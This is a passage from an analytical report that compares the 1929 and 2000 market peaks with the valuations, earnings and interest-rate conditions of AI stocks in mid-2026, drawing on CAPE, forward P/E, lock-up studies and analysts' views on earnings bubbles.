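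By 1999 the Fed was steering the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It raised its target six times, from 4.75% in June 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000. Only the first four rises, which took the target to 5.75%, came before the Nasdaq peaked, and the first three merely reversed cuts it had made in 1998 after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The yield on ten-year government bonds had risen more, from about 4.5% in October 1998 to about 6.7% in January 2000.

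*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) has the most detailed record of issuance, but its table leaves out some kinds of offering, such as those of foreign companies whose shares trade in America through depositary receipts.

| Year | IPOs | Money raised | Average first-day gain | IPOs that doubled on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 677 | $42 billion | 17% | no count |
| 1997 | 474 | $32 billion | 14% | 2 |
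| 1998 | 283 | $34 billion | 22% | 12 |
| 1999 | 476 | $65 billion | 71% | 115 |
| 2000 | 380 | $65 billion | 56% | 78 |
| 2001 | 80 | $35 billion | 14% | 0 |

The number of IPOs was highest in 1996, so anyone who relied on that count would have sold more than three years too early. First-day gains were a later and clearer sign. They averaged 15% between 1990 and 1998, then jumped in 1999, about a year before the market peaked. Of the 78 IPOs that doubled on their first day in 2000, 48 did so in the first quarter.

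Ritter's table doesn't cover follow-on offerings, in which a company already listed on a stock exchange sells more shares. *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006) covers both initial and follow-on offerings by internet companies. These offerings raised $53.6 billion between April 1999 and April 2000, with a monthly peak of $9.7 billion in February 2000, just before prices began to fall.

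Margin debt, the money investors borrow from brokers against their shares, roughly doubled between the end of 1998 and March 2000, to about $278 billion. That was less than 2% of the value of American shares, compared with about 10% for brokers' loans in 1929. The two statistics differ in coverage, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Measured from month-end to month-end, the Nasdaq fell 74% by October 2002 and the S&P 500 fell 46% by September 2002. The S&P 500 regained its peak in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, and the Nasdaq in 2015.

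### Lock-ups and the fall of internet shares

A company usually sells only about a fifth of its shares in an IPO. The founders, employees and early investors who own the rest agree not to sell for a lock-up period, which lasts six months in about 90% of cases. After the rush of IPOs in 1999, many lock-ups ended around the same time. Schultz estimates that more than $200 billion of internet shares came out of lock-up between December 1999 and March 2000, about four times what the companies raised from new shares in a year.

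Ofek and Richardson argue in *DotCom Mania* that the expiry of lock-ups helped to end the boom. Pessimists can normally hold down the price of an overpriced share by short selling, which means borrowing the share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. Ofek and Richardson say there were few internet shares to borrow because most were in lock-up, so optimists set the price. When the lock-ups ended, a new group of owners could sell, and many of them were less optimistic than the public.

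In the five days up to the end of its lock-up, the average internet share fell 4.1% relative to other internet shares. On average, fewer than one insider per company sold shares in the month before the lock-up ended, compared with about four in each of the next few months. Ofek and Richardson suggest that these sales stopped the rise in prices, which discouraged people who had bought only because prices were rising. Their index of internet shares fell from 1,030 to 430 in March and April 2000. Cochrane (2002), in *Stocks as Money*, also links the high prices to a shortage of shares.

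Schultz tested the idea by dividing internet companies into three groups and comparing their losses between 13 March and 17 April 2000.

| Lock-up | Fall in share price |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 61% |
| Ending or recently ended | 61% |
| Ended about three months ago or more | 54% |

If new supply had caused the crash, companies whose insiders still couldn't sell should have done best, but they did slightly worse than the rest. Selling in one company might still have lowered the prices of others, so Schultz also checked whether internet shares as a whole did worse when many lock-ups ended. His largest estimate is that expiring lock-ups accounted for 13 percentage points of a 58% fall, and some estimates are much lower or zero. The fall in the wider market accounted for about 42 points. The published version, *Downward‐Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2008), reaches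 the same conclusion.

Schultz's comparison is strong evidence against lock-ups as the main cause, but it doesn't explain why the wider market fell or rule out that months of insider selling had already weakened demand before March. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues found that institutions such as mutual funds and hedge funds did most of the buying during the boom, then began to sell in mid-March 2000 while individuals bought more. They also found little evidence that lock-ups mattered. They favour a theory in which professionals knowingly ride a bubble until enough of them sell at once. Some professionals may have begun cutting their exposure earlier, since Brunnermeier and Nagel found that hedge funds' exposure to technology shares, relative to the market, peaked in September 1999.

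In Dalio's account, bubbles end when investors need cash and sell assets to get it. An institution may sell for that reason when its own investors want their money back, but a fund that sells because it expects others to sell doesn't need cash, so its selling doesn't fit his account well. The 1929 crash, with its loans and forced sales, fits much better.

### What two cases can establish

CAPE was 33 at the 1929 peak and 44 at the 2000 peak, so there is no fixed CAPE level at which markets crash. A large fall doesn't require heavy borrowing, since the Nasdaq lost three-quarters of its value after the 2000 peak without it. Higher interest rates don't reliably end a boom either. The Fed raised rates by three percentage points between February 1994 and February 1995, more than before either crash, and the boom of the 1990s followed.

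Two cases can't show how likely a crash is when shares are expensive, rates are rising and companies are selling many new shares. People study 1929 and 2000 because they ended in crashes, so they may overlook similar markets that didn't. If the same conditions had occurred ten times, with crashes only in 1929 and 2000, the crash rate would be one in five, but someone who studied only those two cases would see a crash every time.

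White looks for runs of high stock returns since 1871 and finds six booms, in the 1920s, 1940s, 1950s, 1960s, 1980s and 1990s. Four ended in crashes, but the 1946 crash caused little alarm and the market recovered from the 1987 crash within two years. Only the booms that ended in 1929 and 2000 led to severe, lasting losses, so a comparison limited to those two leaves out the booms that ended less badly. Because White selected the booms by returns alone, they don't show how often all of Dalio's signals occurred together.

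Warnings that came too early are also easy to forget after a crash. White describes a forecasting model by Owen Lamont, the investor who counts share issuance among the signs of a bubble. Using data up to the end of 1994, the model predicted that American shares would earn slightly less than short-term government debt over the next five years. Shares instead returned between 12% and 27% a year after inflation. Anyone who now says that a signal appeared a certain time before the peak is choosing the threshold for danger already knowing when the peak came.

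### The two peaks compared

The discount rate and the federal funds rate are different rates, so their changes are more comparable than their levels. The figures for new shares also differ in what they cover.

| | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Dow: 3 September 1929 | Nasdaq: 10 March 2000; S&P 500: 24 March 2000 |
| CAPE | 32.6 | 44.2 (December 1999) |
| Time with CAPE above 25 before the peak | 8 to 20 months | more than 3 years |
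| Forward P/E | no data | about 25 |
| Fed's interest rate | discount rate: 3.5% to 6%, January 1928 to August 1929 | federal funds target: 4.75% to 6.5%, June 1999 to May 2000 |
| Time from first rate rise to peak | about 19 months | about 8 months (Nasdaq) |
| Rate on brokers' loans | 8–9% in summer 1929, up from just over 4% in January 1928 | not compared |
| New shares | all common shares: $0.7 billion (1927), $2.1 billion (1928), $5.1 billion (1929) | IPOs only: $34 billion (1998), $65 billion (1999), $65 billion (2000) |
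| Time from jump in issuance to peak | 1 to 2 years | about 1 year (IPO proceeds) |
| Average first-day IPO gain | no data | 71% (1999), 56% (2000) |
| Shares leaving lock-up | no data | over $200 billion of internet shares, December 1999 to March 2000 |
| Borrowing against shares | $8.5 billion, about 10% of market value | about $278 billion, under 2% of market value |
| Growth in borrowing before the peak | nearly doubled in 21 months | roughly doubled in 15 months |
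| Fall, by month-end prices | Dow: 82% in 34 months | S&P 500: 46% in about 2 years; Nasdaq: 74% in about 2½ years |
| Return to the peak | Dow: November 1954 | S&P 500: 2007; Nasdaq: 2015 |

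## Price data: how expensive AI stocks were in mid-2026

In August 2026, American shares cost more relative to the past ten years' profits than at the 1929 peak, and nearly as much as at the 2000 peak. Relative to the profits analysts expected over the next year, they cost about a fifth less than in 2000. Much of the argument over AI stocks is about which comparison to trust.

Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the S&P 500's CAPE at 39.5 in June, higher than in about 99% of its history. Daily estimates were slightly higher, at 41.43 on 12 June (Multpl's *Shiller PE Ratio*, 2026) and 42.06 on 18 August (Fisher Investments' *Escape from CAPE Fear(s)*). The August figure is well above the 32.6 of September 1929 and about 5% below the record of 44.2. The asset manager Vanguard (2026), which compares prices with its own estimate of fair value, also placed American shares at the 99th percentile on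 30 June. Dalio's price measure may have been lower, because it relies partly on analysts' forecasts.

Forward P/E fell from 20.4 on 30 June to 19.6 on 28 August, according to *Earnings Insight*, a report from the data company FactSet (Butters, 2026). It was also 19.6 on 31 July (FactSet, 2026) and 20.0 a week later (Butters, 2026, *S&P 500 Earnings Season Update*). The ten-year average is 19.0, and the ratio was about 25 in March 2000. It fell between June and August because forecast earnings rose 7.4% while share prices rose 3.1%. The ratio was much closer to its old peak at the start of the year. Econbrowser's *SP500 CAPE at 40* (2026), which uses another provider's data, gives 22 for January and 24 for the peak before 2000.

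The ten largest companies made up about 38% of the S&P 500 in July, about ten percentage points more than the leaders of the dot-com era did, according to Chase (2026). If those ten lost a quarter of their value and the other shares didn't change, the index would fall by nearly 10%. But concentration isn't a reliable sign of a bubble. S&P Global found that it was similarly high in mid-2025 and had last been that high in the mid-1960s, not in 1929 or 2000.

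On forecast earnings, the largest technology companies were hardly more expensive than other companies. According to Investing.com's *Goldman* (2026), strategists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs calculated that the forward P/E of the five largest American stocks was only slightly above that of the other 495 in the index. Software companies worldwide had a P/E about 20% above the market's, compared with nearly 200% around 2000. The most expensive sectors in Butters were industrials (24.1) and consumer discretionary (23.6), which includes Amazon and Tesla. Information technology, which includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, must therefore have been below 23.6.

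Tesla and Palantir were exceptions. In January, Tesla traded at more than 300 times its earnings, and Palantir, which sells AI surveillance software, at more than 100 times its sales, according to *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026). The market did resemble 2000 when prices were compared with sales, which leaves out the effect of high profit margins. Grantham's firm calculated that companies priced at more than ten times their sales made up over 30% of American market value in October 2025 (GMO, 2025).

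| Yardstick | 1929 | 2000 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 32.6 | 44.2 (December 1999) | 39.5 (June); 42.1 (18 August) |
| P/E on the past year's earnings | 20 to 21 | 35, according to Grantham | 26.4 (28 August) |
| Forward P/E | no data | about 25 | 19.6 (28 August) |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | no data | about 28% | about 38% (July) |
| Extra P/E of software companies | no data | nearly 200% | about 20% |
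| Market value priced above ten times sales | no data | similar to 2025 | over 30% (October 2025) |

Dalio's phrase "close to—not at" describes the market's CAPE quite well when compared with its 2000 level, but it doesn't describe forward P/E. CAPE had also already passed its 1929 level.

### Why CAPE and forward P/E disagree

Suppose a chipmaker's share costs $200. After adjusting for inflation, the company earned $2 per share in each of the first seven years of the past decade, then $4, $6 and $10 as AI companies rushed to buy its chips. Analysts expect $16 next year. The forward P/E is 12.5 ($200 divided by $16), so the share looks much cheaper than the market. But earnings averaged only $3.40 over the ten years, so the share's CAPE is about 59 ($200 divided by $3.40), higher than the market's has ever been.

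If the company keeps earning $16, its ten-year average will eventually reach $16 too, and its CAPE will fall to 12.5 without any change in the share price, so today's CAPE is misleading. But if rivals build more factories and earnings drop back to $4, forward P/E is the misleading ratio, because investors willing to pay 20 times earnings will pay only $80, and today's buyer will lose 60%. Neither ratio shows which outcome is more likely, because that depends on the market for chips.

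The S&P 500 as a whole was in a similar but milder position. It closed at 7,731 on 28 August, so a forward P/E of 19.6 implies forecast earnings of about $394 per index unit. A CAPE of 42 implies average earnings of about $184 over the past ten years. Forecast earnings were therefore about 2.1 times the ten-year average. The same calculation gives about 1.8 times for the 2000 peak. Buyers in 2026 were paying less for each dollar of forecast profit than buyers in 2000, but the forecasts were further above average earnings over the previous decade.

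### Valuation bubble or earnings bubble

Grantham published *Valuing AI* in January 2026 with the financial historian Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second part. GMO calls a market a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Grantham writes that GMO studied more than 300 bubbles. In large, developed stock markets, prices had always fallen all the way back to the old trend until the American peak of December 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022 but recovered after ChatGPT appeared. Grantham treats this as an interrupted bubble, but the trend may also have changed, and GMO's rule can't show which explanation is right until prices fall.

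Chancellor bases the valuation case on three measures: a CAPE of 40 in January (the highest outside the very peak of the internet bubble), a record ratio of market value to GDP, and a record proportion of the market trading at over ten times sales. Fortune (2026) quotes Grantham's view that only 1929, 1972, 1999–2000 and 2021 had surpassed the current extremes in CAPE and price-to-book, the ratio of share price to book value. Lichtenberg attributes that finding to the January paper, but the paper's text gives no price-to-book figure. The list is also wrong for CAPE, since the paper gives peaks of 32.6 for 1929 and 38.6 for 2021, both below January's 40.

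Goldman's strategists, led by Peter Oppenheimer, concluded in a note of 3 August that technology had no valuation bubble "but there may be an earnings bubble." They used a one-stage dividend discount model, the kind Heaton and Lucas applied to the 1990s, to calculate the growth that would justify share prices. This implied growth was below its dot-com peak, but technology companies' actual earnings growth over the past ten years was far above its 2000 peak.

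Owen Lamont's figures seem to contradict Goldman's, but the two measure expected growth differently. Lamont uses analysts' forecasts, while Goldman infers growth from what investors pay for stocks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real* that analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth for the S&P 500 had reached 20.2% a year, above the 18.6% of 2000. Both sets of figures can be right if analysts were more optimistic than in 2000 and investors believed them less.

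Peter Berezin, chief strategist at BCA Research, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. The public summary of the firm's note describes AI as "primarily an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble" and says it will burst, though indicators of AI demand didn't suggest this would happen soon. Berezin defines an earnings bubble as one in which investors assume that current profit growth will continue indefinitely, according to *Federal Reserve Policy Risks AI-Fueled Stock Bubble, Wall Street Warns* (Duprey, 2026). His examples include banks before 2008 and companies that profited from working from home during the pandemic. Such shares can look cheap right up to the fall, because analysts usually cut their forecasts only after the price has dropped.

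In *The Earnings Bubble Risk*, Berezin's colleague Pramanik considers this kind of bubble more dangerous for the economy. If investors merely overpay for a company's shares, the company may still have useful factories and loyal customers after the share price falls. If its profits come from a building boom, new orders also collapse when the boom ends, and there are too many data centres.

Dhaval Joshi, a former BCA strategist, prefers the term "profit margin bubble". *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his argument that chipmakers can charge very high prices only until supply catches up with demand. He pointed to DDR3, an almost obsolete memory chip whose price had risen 600% in less than a year. That increase looks more like the result of a shortage than of a lasting advantage, since nobody would design a new product around a 20-year-old chip.

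Grantham and Goldman disagree less than their labels suggest. Chancellor also expects profits to fall, and writes that the investment boom inflates them. Goldman's finding of no valuation bubble holds only if earnings forecasts are roughly right. If earnings came in 22% below forecast, the market's true forward P/E would be about 25, the same as the published figure for March 2000. That comparison makes 2026 look a little too expensive relative to 2000, because the 2000 forecasts also turned out to be far too high. Grantham and Goldman still disagree about whether current profits are a reasonable basis for judging a price.

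One criticism of CAPE applies especially to technology companies. Accounting rules make companies deduct research spending from profits immediately, even if the research pays off for years. This lowers reported earnings and raises CAPE. Dino Palazzo of the Federal Reserve Board attributes CAPE's false warnings since the 1990s to this rule and to irregular write-downs, according to The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* of 24 July 2026. If Palazzo is right, a CAPE of 42 overstates how expensive shares are.

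Fisher Investments, an asset manager, points out that CAPE's ten-year average of earnings still includes the lockdowns of 2020, when profits were unusually low. Its other objection, that CAPE adjusts past earnings for inflation but not the share price, is weaker because the share price is already in today's dollars.

### What second-quarter profits consisted of

S&P 500 earnings for April to June 2026 rose 52.0% from a year earlier, the fastest growth since 2021, according to Butters. Without Alphabet and Amazon, the increase was 33.8%.

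Alphabet and Amazon own shares in other companies and must count any rise in the value of those shares as profit, even if they haven't sold them. Alphabet recorded a gain of $98 billion, mostly from shares it hadn't sold, and earned $9.11 per share, while analysts had expected $2.88. Amazon recorded a gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. J.P. Morgan Asset Management (2026) notes that unrealized gains on Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made up an unusually high share of the whole index's earnings.

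These gains make it harder to tell a valuation bubble from an earnings bubble. When investors pay more for Anthropic, Amazon's reported profit rises, so Amazon's shares look cheaper relative to past earnings. If Anthropic's value falls, Amazon has to report a loss on its stake.

The gains still explain only part of the boom. Without the two companies' gains and ordinary profits, profit growth was 33.8%, more than twice the five-year average. Some of that growth had nothing to do with AI. Energy companies' profits, for instance, rose 146%, mainly because oil was more expensive.

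Chipmakers increased their profits by 142% and their sales by 80%, so their profit margin (profit per dollar of sales) rose by about a third. If the margin returned to its level of a year earlier while sales stayed the same, their profits would fall by about a quarter. Goldman Sachs has cited rising margins across American companies as a reassuring difference from the late 1990s, when margins shrank. Joshi sees high margins as the danger. Although they give companies more room to absorb higher costs, they also leave profits with further to fall.

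Much of this profit comes from other AI companies' spending. The total is hard to calculate because the same dollar can appear in several companies' sales. In May, Goldman Sachs expected businesses that benefit from AI infrastructure to provide about half of the S&P 500's earnings growth in 2026 (*The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb*, 2026). Chancellor attributes a very large share of Nvidia's earnings to data centres under construction. Some of the money also returns to the company that spent it. Nvidia committed $100 billion in 2025 to OpenAI, which was to spend it on Nvidia's products. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, sells it cloud computing and buys Nvidia's chips to provide that computing.

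The profits from circular deals are real, since the chips exist and people use them. But if investors stop funding OpenAI, its suppliers lose a customer and its shareholders lose part of their investment at the same time.

Depreciation makes the boom look more profitable than it may turn out to be. A company that buys equipment deducts the price from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use the equipment. But the seller reports its profit immediately, as the strategist Gerard Minack points out in a passage Chancellor quotes.

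Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips a year for three years, then stops. The chips cost the chipmaker $20 billion a year to make, and the cloud company spreads the cost of each purchase over six years in its accounts. The table leaves out what the cloud company earns by renting out the chips.

| Year | Chips bought | Chipmaker's profit | Cloud company's depreciation | Combined effect on profits |
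|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion | +$30 billion |
| 2 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | +$20 billion |
| 3 | $60 billion | $40 billion | $30 billion | +$10 billion |
| 4 | nothing | nothing | $30 billion | −$30 billion |

Combined profits rise in the first year, before any customer has paid for AI. Even if purchases stay steady, the boost to profits shrinks each year, so spending has to keep growing to sustain it. When purchases stop, the chipmaker's profit disappears at once, but the cloud company's depreciation continues. Its customers would have to pay at least $30 billion in the fourth year to cover that depreciation.

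Depreciating the chips over three years instead of six would raise the first year's depreciation from $10 billion to $20 billion. Chancellor reports that Google and Microsoft lengthened the assumed lives of their servers and chips from three years in 2020 to six in 2025, and Meta from three to five and a half. The new schedules are accurate if the chips stay useful that long, but if better chips replace them sooner, the companies have been overstating their profits.

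Berezin estimated in late 2025 that five large cloud companies would own about $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030, and that depreciation on those assets could exceed the companies' combined earnings, according to Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble*. If the companies depreciate each asset evenly over six years, $2 trillion of assets means about $330 billion of depreciation a year.

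Spending on equipment shows up sooner in cash flow, which counts the full price when the company pays it. Lichtenberg notes in the article on Joshi that Google's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was negative in the latest results for the first time in its history. Its parent company, Alphabet, was reporting by far the largest investment gain in the index at the time.

OpenAI, one of the developers at the end of this chain, was still losing money. Chancellor cites projections of $12 billion in revenue and an $8 billion operating loss for 2025, and OpenAI's own forecasts of losses of $17 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2027. All of these figures are forecasts from before the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still private, so the second-quarter reports of listed companies show their suppliers' earnings but not the two developers' losses.

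The evidence therefore partly supports the earnings-bubble argument. Paper gains, unusually high margins and delayed costs all raised second-quarter profits, and all three could reverse if AI spending fell. But profits would also be strong if AI were simply a very good business. It is not yet clear whether the people and companies that use AI will pay enough to cover the depreciation.

### How shares moved in June, July and August

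AI stocks swung sharply during the summer without causing a market crash. In early June the memory-chip maker Micron reached a market value of $1 trillion, and on 5 June the market dropped as investors wondered whether AI stocks had risen too far, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs doubles down on stock market outlook for 2026* (2026). On 14 July, IBM fell 25%, its worst day on record, after reporting revenue 3.7% below forecasts. Analysts at two banks cut their estimates only afterwards, which fits Berezin's argument.

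The largest AI spenders reported results at the end of July. Over the week of 26 to 31 July, Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, while Alphabet fell by up to 4% and Meta by nearly 10%, according to Lichtenberg's report on the Goldman note. Most of Microsoft's rise came from a one-day gain of 17%, which added nearly $500 billion to its market value. Lichtenberg says investors had begun to ask whether each company could afford its spending. That fits Alphabet's negative cash flow, but one week of share prices for four companies is weak evidence for any explanation.

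Chip stocks had also weakened. Goldman's note says that the shares that had been rising fastest reversed sharply in the weeks before it, and in August Joshi said that the boom in semiconductor shares was "unwinding" and had further to go. FTSE Russell's *Global Equity Insights* (2026) describes shares tied to AI spending as moving in both directions while the broad market was little affected by the concerns. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally beat the ordinary index by more than 7.3%, its first lead of that size since 2009.

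Despite record profits, companies that beat analysts' forecasts gained only 0.6% on average around their results, compared with the usual 1.0%. On 28 August, J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up* made the bullish case that prices had yet to reflect the profits fully. Investors may instead have doubted that the profits would last. Neither explanation fits Grantham's description of a market in which investors pay the highest multiples when profits are highest. The reaction also fits poorly with Berezin's definition, since investors who expected growth to continue indefinitely would presumably have paid more for it.

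### Long-run returns and timing

Valuation ratios are more useful for estimating returns over ten years than over one. *Quarterly Review and Outlook Using the CAPE Ratio* (Shiller and Black, 2026) compares past CAPE levels with returns over the following ten years. It forecasts returns before inflation, including dividends, of 3.2% a year for American shares, which had a CAPE of 36.5, and 8.2% a year for European shares, which had a CAPE of 21.4. The American CAPE was higher by August, so the same method would give a lower forecast.

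Shiller and Black's 95% range is wide, from a loss of 5.9% a year to a gain of 12.4%. At those rates, $100 would become between about $54 and about $320 after ten years, with a central estimate of $137. Better data may narrow the range. Rui Ma and colleagues calculate CAPE from the past earnings of the companies now in the index, instead of those that were in it at the time. According to The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* of 20 February 2026, they report that their method explains over half of the variation in ten-year returns, even for periods they didn't use to build it.

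Even a perfect ten-year forecast wouldn't give the date of a crash. Suppose CAPE is certain to fall from 42 to 25 within ten years. If it falls evenly, shareholders lose about 5% a year, which growing profits and dividends could offset. If it falls in a single year, they lose about 40%, then recover as profits grow. An investor who holds for the full decade could end up with much the same amount in both cases, but one who has borrowed against the shares might be forced to sell after a sudden fall, before prices recover.

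Fisher Investments similarly notes that steep market falls since 1925 have begun at CAPE levels ranging from below 17.8, the median, to 43.5. In the fall that began in March 1937, share prices dropped 60% from a starting CAPE of only 22. Shiller and Black warn against using their forecasts to time the market.

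## Interest-rate data: what higher yields meant for AI stocks in mid-2026

In August 2026, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest level in nearly two decades, but the Federal Reserve had not raised its own interest rate. Dalio says rising rates can end a bubble, so it matters whether he means bond yields or the Fed's rate.

### What the Fed and bond investors did

The Fed cut its target range for the federal funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, October and December 2025, then left it at 3.5% to 3.75% in January, March, April and June 2026, according to Fox Business' *Federal Reserve leaves interest rates unchanged as Warsh era begins* (2026). The June vote, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, was unanimous. In July the Fed held the rate again, but three of the twelve voters wanted to raise it by a quarter of a point. Many officials thought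 a rise would probably be necessary if inflation didn't come down, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

On 28 August Warsh told the Fed's Jackson Hole conference that inflation was still too high and suggested that rates might have to rise in the coming months (Rugaber, 2026). Market prices implied about a 36% chance of a September rise on the eve of the speech and about 57% immediately after it (Kroll, 2026).

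Bond yields had already risen without any action by the Fed. In the table below, the February figures for 10- and 30-year yields come from YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) and Convextrade's *30Y Treasury Yield in 2026*, and the August figures come from Advisor Perspectives' *Treasury Yields Snapshot* (2026) and FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The two-year figures are monthly averages from ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 2-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

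| Interest rate | Earlier in 2026 | August 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's target range | 3.5–3.75% (January) | 3.5–3.75% | none |
| Two-year yield | 3.80% (April) | 4.22% | +0.42 |
| Ten-year yield | 4.03% (23 February) | 4.68% (14 August) | +0.65 |
| Thirty-year yield | 4.64% (27 February) | 5.27% (21 August) | +0.63 |

Long-term rates were still rising in August. The ten-year yield reached 4.75% on 18 August, its highest since January 2025, according to Trading Economics' *US 10Y Bond Yield Hits 19-month High* (2026). It had been higher in October 2023. The two-year yield had stopped rising, and its average was the same in July and August.

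Teckchandani's *Ray Dalio's warning to investors* quotes Dalio as saying in June that a debt crisis was visible in "long rates rising relative to short rates". Long rates had risen relative to the Fed's rate, which hadn't moved, but not relative to the two-year yield. The gap between the 30-year and two-year yields was about 1.1 percentage points in April and about 1.0 points in August.

Dalio also put inflation at 3.5% to 4%, which was about right. Consumer prices rose 3.4% in the year to July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026), down from 4.2% in the year to May. The Fed's 2% target applies instead to the personal consumption expenditures price index, which Fed staff estimated had risen 3.7% in the year to June.

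More than half of the 3.4% came from March to May, when the war in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices. Consumer prices then fell 0.4% in June and rose 0.1% in July. Prices excluding food and energy rose 2.5% over the year. So investors who worried about inflation in August were concerned less about the latest monthly figures than about whether the slowdown would last.

### Dalio's forecast of easier money

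In October 2025, Dalio had expected interest rates to fall. He told CNBC that bubbles don't burst until monetary policy tightens, and that easing was more likely at the time because many parts of the economy were weakening, investingLive reported. His forecast held for about two months, with the Fed cutting rates the next day and again in December.

The weakening he described didn't continue. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, little changed over two years, and employers added jobs much faster in the first half of the year than in 2025. By July, market prices implied a quarter-point rise in interest rates by September and another by the end of March 2027. The median professional forecaster in a New York Fed survey, however, expected no change until a cut in early 2028.

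By the rule Dalio stated in October, nothing had burst the bubble by the end of August, because the Fed hadn't tightened. The Fed had been raising rates for months before share prices peaked in both 1929 and 2000. The broader trigger Dalio named on the podcast, rising interest rates, fits the 2026 data better. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) said some of the increases in market rates between the June and July meetings ranked in about the top tenth of the past two decades.

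### Why future profits are worth less

Higher rates reduce today's value of money that arrives later. An investor who requires a return of 7% a year will pay about $25.80 for a promise of $100 in twenty years. At 7.5%, the same promise is worth about $23.50, or 9% less. The same rate increase lowers the value of $100 due next year by only about 0.5%. Companies that expect most of their profits in the distant future are therefore the most exposed to higher rates.

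For a share whose payouts grow at a constant rate for ever, the calculation reduces to the formula Heaton and Lucas applied to the 1990s:

price = next year's payout / (required return − growth)

If a share will pay $2 next year, the payout grows 5% a year and investors require a 7% return, the price is $2 divided by 0.02 (7% minus 5%), or $100. If the required return rises half a point to 7.5%, the price falls 20% to $80, which is $2 divided by 0.025.

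A share in a slower-growing company that will pay $5 next year and grow by 2% a year is also worth $100 at a required return of 7%, but about $91 at 7.5%. The half-point increase matters less here because the gap between required return and growth started at five points instead of two.

This arithmetic supports Dalio's argument that rising rates endanger expensive growth shares, but it describes 2026 badly if everything else stays fixed. The ten-year yield rose by 0.65 points between late February and mid-August. With a two-point gap, an equal rise in the required return would have cut the share price by about a quarter. The S&P 500 instead gained 12.3% in the first eight months of the year, and its information technology companies returned 22.9% including dividends, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026).

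Several explanations could reconcile the two. Profit forecasts rose quickly, and a payout 25% higher would by itself cancel the 20% fall in the example. Investors may also have accepted a smaller extra return for the risk of owning shares, so that the required return rose by less than the bond yield. Finally, the formula applies to a permanent change in rates, and investors may have doubted that this one would last.

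AI stocks also varied in how much their value depended on distant profits. Chipmakers were earning record profits in 2026, so they depended less on distant profits than the loss-making internet companies of 2000 had. OpenAI was still losing money, which made it closer to those internet companies.

### How much growth shares need to beat bonds

Public data is enough to roughly estimate the gauge's second measure, the profit growth that shares need to beat bonds. According to SIFMA, the S&P 500 rose 19.0% in the year to August 2026, or 20.3% with dividends. That implies a dividend yield of about 1.1% at the August price.

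The ten-year bond yielded 4.68% and the index paid 1.1% in dividends, so dividends and the share price had to grow by about 3.6% a year for the index to match the bond. The required growth would have been 2.9% at late February's ten-year yield, assuming the same dividend yield. It was 4.2% against the 30-year bond in August.

These hurdles are lower than in 2000. In January of that year the ten-year yield was about 6.7%, so the same dividend yield would have required dividends to grow by 5.6% a year. But in the data Heaton and Lucas used, dividends grew by an average of 1.4% a year after inflation between 1872 and 1998. If that continued and inflation returned to the Fed's 2% target, dividends would grow by about 3.4% a year and shares would return slightly less than the ten-year bond.

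Share buybacks make this comparison too pessimistic. When a company buys back shares, its later profits are divided among fewer shares, so profit per share can grow faster than total profit. Companies use buybacks much more now than they did for most of that period. But matching a government bond is a low standard, because shareholders take much more risk. An investor who wanted four percentage points more than the bond would have needed growth of 7.6% a year. That is faster than the American economy, which was growing at 6.5% in the second quarter before adjusting for inflation. The market as a whole can't outgrow the economy forever, though a single company can do so for years.

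### Estimates of the equity risk premium

The equity risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over government bonds. Nobody can observe it directly, and published estimates for 2026 ranged from below zero to more than four percentage points.

The simplest way to estimate the premium is to subtract a bond yield from the earnings yield, which is profit divided by price. The forward P/E was 19.6 on 28 August, which gives an earnings yield of 5.1%. That is about 0.4 points above the ten-year bond yield in mid-August and about 0.2 points below the 30-year yield, so the premium is positive or negative depending on the bond used. Strategists at National Bank of Canada compared shares with long-term bonds and found a negative premium for the first time in more than 20 years, according to FXStreet's *S&P 500* (2026). They said it had stayed negative for some time in 1997–2000,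 and that conditions tend to become harder for shares as the 30-year yield approaches 5.5%.

The strategist Ed Yardeni used the ten-year yield and reached a more optimistic conclusion, described in *The S&P 500 Has a 5% Problem* (Cingari, 2026). At a yield of 4.68%, he put the fair level for the S&P 500 at 8,300, about 6.6% above its level on 17 August. At 5%, the fair P/E would be 20, and the fair level would be close to where the index stood that day. The same calculation at 5.5% gives a fair level about 9% below the index.

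Yardeni's method has had a poor record since the 1990s. It rated shares as cheap almost all the time and gave no warning of the fall in 2008. He argues that the Fed distorted it by holding interest rates near zero and that it works again now that yields are more normal. But even at normal yields, an earnings yield and a bond yield are different kinds of return, because company profits tend to rise with inflation and the payments on an ordinary bond don't.

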